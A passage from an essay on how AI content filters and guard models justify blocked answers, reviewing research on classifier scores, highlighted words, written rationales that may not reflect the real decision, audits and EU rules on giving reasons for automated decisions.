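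Using a trained scorer to find sources removes much of what makes matching easy to check, because an auditor has to trust another model's judgement. Li and colleagues describe a high ranking as evidence for a person to review, and "not a definitive causal claim".

### Scores, rule numbers and highlighted words

A classifier's score is a poor explanation. A user who learns that an answer scored 0.72 for harassment knows the category but not what raised the score. *LPG* (2026) describes a guard model that gives a more useful reason. It receives a numbered list of rules and names the one that the text broke, as in "unsafe, policy 4". The user could read rule 4 and argue that it doesn't apply, and a reviewer can compare the rule with the text to judge whether the guard applied it correctly.

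Developers can also use software to highlight the words that influenced a classifier most. One method, LIME, changes or removes words and measures the effect on the score. Others calculate how sensitive the score is to each word, or rely on the attention weights the model uses to combine information from different words. However, these methods often identify different words as the most influential.

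*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) compared the rankings that four methods produced, using a measure called Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The two methods that agreed most scored about 0.45, which means they put roughly 28% of word pairs in opposite orders. LIME's rankings had almost no relation to the others, partly because LIME scores whole words rather than pieces of words. A user could get a different reason for the same block depending on which method the company used.

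*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar problem in a classifier for toxic comments. One method attributed most of a verdict to a few words, while another spread it across the whole comment. The second explanation may be closer to how the classifier works, but it is hard to use because no word stands out.

Researchers often test highlighted words by running the classifier on those words alone. If the full answer scores 0.90 and the highlighted words score 0.88, those words seem enough to explain the verdict. But *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes that such results are useful mainly for ranking highlighting methods, because a high or low value has no clear meaning by itself. An auditor could learn which of two methods is better without knowing whether either is good enough to support an appeal.

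Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained a guard called Arbiter to quote the phrases in a prompt that led it to an "unsafe" verdict. Arbiter writes the strongest case that the prompt is harmless and the strongest case that it is harmful, then compares the two to reach its verdict. The researchers report tests showing that the verdicts depended on the quoted phrases. They also say that most guards give no explanation, and that those that write out their reasoning generally haven't been tested in this way.

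### Written rationales

A guard model can also produce a written explanation of its verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that take a written policy and a text and return a verdict along with their reasoning about how the policy applies. A developer can read the reasoning, and an outsider with the same model, policy and text can repeat the check. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate.

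A written rationale may not describe what produced the verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) examined a guard that writes its reasoning before its verdict. When Na made the guard write new reasoning for the same texts, the majority verdict changed in only 5% of cases. A linear probe of the guard's activations gave about the same confidence that a text was harmful, roughly 0.67, near the start of the reasoning and at the verdict. A model of the same size trained without written reasoning was practically as accurate. Na concludes that the guard usually decides first and then justifies the decision.

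The repeated trials are weaker evidence for this than they may seem, because a guard that reasoned well every time would also keep reaching the same verdict. The probe and the accuracy comparison are more convincing. They show that the reasoning rarely changes the verdict, but not that the stated reasons are false. A more direct test would replace the guard's reasoning with an argument for the opposite conclusion and check whether the verdict changed to match.

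Na's *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) repeated the first test on a guard for text and images. New reasoning changed 2.5% of the verdicts on text and 7.8% of those on images. This supports the earlier result, although the same researcher ran both studies.

A guard's rationale sometimes contradicts its verdict. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe guards that identify a danger in their reasoning but pass the text as safe, or that block a text after giving only reasons to allow it. They trained a guard to avoid both errors and had a model grade how well each rationale followed the policy and supported the verdict. A guard trained with an alternative method scored higher for consistency on model responses (9.7 compared with 9.4), but its verdicts were slightly less accurate, so consistent reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct decision. Someone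 appealing a block may find inconsistent reasoning more useful, because a reviewer can see at once that the stated reason doesn't justify the block.

A guard can also give false reasons for a correct verdict. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested guards that judge pictures with text, such as memes. They split each rationale into small factual claims and had a model check them against the picture. On one set of memes, a simple method classified 66.4% correctly, and the pictures supported 73.3% of its visual claims. A more elaborate method raised accuracy to 72.0%, but the share of supported claims fell to 63.9%. Even when all the visual claims were right, some rationales identified the wrong kind of harm or called a harmless meme harmful.

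These rates don't apply to text filters, which have no picture to misdescribe. But a text filter could still block a dangerous answer for the wrong reason. The false reason could matter as much as the verdict if the user appeals, and a reviewer who saw only that the block was correct might never notice the error.

Written reasoning also takes time. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard that decides without writing anything and reconstructs a rationale on request. Its rationales closely resembled those of another guard, Arbiter, with similarity scores of 0.83 to 0.89, but this doesn't show that they report what led to its own decisions.

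### Testing the filter's behaviour

A company could reply that explanations are unnecessary if outsiders can measure how often the filter is wrong. An auditor would send the filter a large set of labelled completions and count the mistakes, without seeing the corpus or the classifier's weights. People judge medical tests in much the same way, by how often they are right.

A company that insisted on written reasons could miss more harmful answers, at least with a guard like one that Na tested. Na set two guards to flag 1% of harmless texts. A small classifier that gave no reasons caught 44.8% of the harmful texts, while a guard that wrote out its reasoning caught 10.1%. The second guard's scores were nearly all close to 0 or 1, which made it hard to set a strict threshold. Na suggests generating an explanation only when someone requests an audit.

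However, error rates can't replace reasons in an appeal. Knowing that the filter is right 99% of the time doesn't help a toxicologist whose answer it wrongly blocked. The rates also depend heavily on the test, as they did for HiveTraceGuard-Pro.

An auditor can investigate a block without relying on the company's explanation by changing the text and sending it again. If a matching filter flagged one span, deleting that span should lift the block, unless another match also exceeds the threshold. If a highlighting method highlighted five words, deleting them should sharply lower the classifier's score. But the same access would help someone trying to evade the filter, so a company might reasonably limit it to approved auditors.

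### Correcting mistakes

A reason is more useful if it leads to a correction. If matching blocks an answer by mistake, the developer can remove the document that the answer matched. A log of who added or removed each document would let an auditor reconstruct why the filter blocked an answer on a given day.

In practice, a large corpus is hard to inspect. If the documents in TraceShield's 1.3-billion-token corpus average 1,000 tokens, it contains 1.3 million documents. At one minute each, one person would need about 21,700 hours to review them, or more than ten years of full-time work. People could review entries after complaints, but most entries would probably go unread.

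Retraining a classifier has less predictable effects, and the total number of blocks may not show them. Suppose a company runs the old and new versions on the same 10,000 completions. The old version blocks 300. The new one allows 70 of those but blocks 60 others. The total falls only to 290, although 130 verdicts have changed. The company should publish the number of changes in each direction as well as the new error rate.

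Guards that read a written policy are somewhere in between. A developer can change one rule and keep a record of the change, but a small change in wording could alter many verdicts. Running the same test on a fixed set of completions would show whether it did.

### Secret corpora

Only people who can see an unsafe corpus can check a reason based on it, and companies have good grounds for keeping it secret. Liu and colleagues warn that even OLMoTrace, which searches ordinary training data, could expose private, copyrighted or toxic text. Disclosing an unsafe corpus would be riskier, because people chose its contents for being harmful. In one example from Das and colleagues, the matched source is a file called "diy-explosives-guide.pdf", and a user who learned where to find it would have little need for the blocked answer.

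A company could show the user only a general reason, such as "matches a known explosives manual", and let an auditor see the document under confidentiality rules. It could also publish a hash, a short code calculated from the text, for each document in its corpus. An auditor who later received a document could calculate its hash and confirm that the document was in the corpus when the company published the hashes. This would stop the company from inventing a source after a complaint, but it wouldn't show that the document belonged in the corpus.

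Companies often withhold a classifier's weights and training examples, which also makes it harder for others to check. But an unpublished corpus of unsafe text more directly undermines the main argument for matching. If nobody outside the company can open the source, users have to trust the company about a match, much as they would about a score.

### Legal duties to give reasons

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires companies that host users' content to give reasons when they restrict it for being illegal or breaking their terms. They must state the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, the law or contract term involved, and how to challenge the decision. Online platforms, apart from small ones, must also handle complaints free of charge and may not decide them by software alone.

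This is close to the ground for appeal described earlier, but it probably doesn't cover a blocked chatbot answer, because the duty applies to information that users provide. The answer comes from the company's own model, and the filter blocks it before the user has posted anything. If the user posted a chatbot answer on a social network and the network removed it, the network would owe them a statement of reasons.

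EU data protection law gives people a right to information about fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A single blocked answer would rarely qualify, but closing someone's account after repeated blocks might. In a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that handing over a formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A regulator could check a disputed match against a corpus of unsafe text in the same way, without anyone publishing the corpus.
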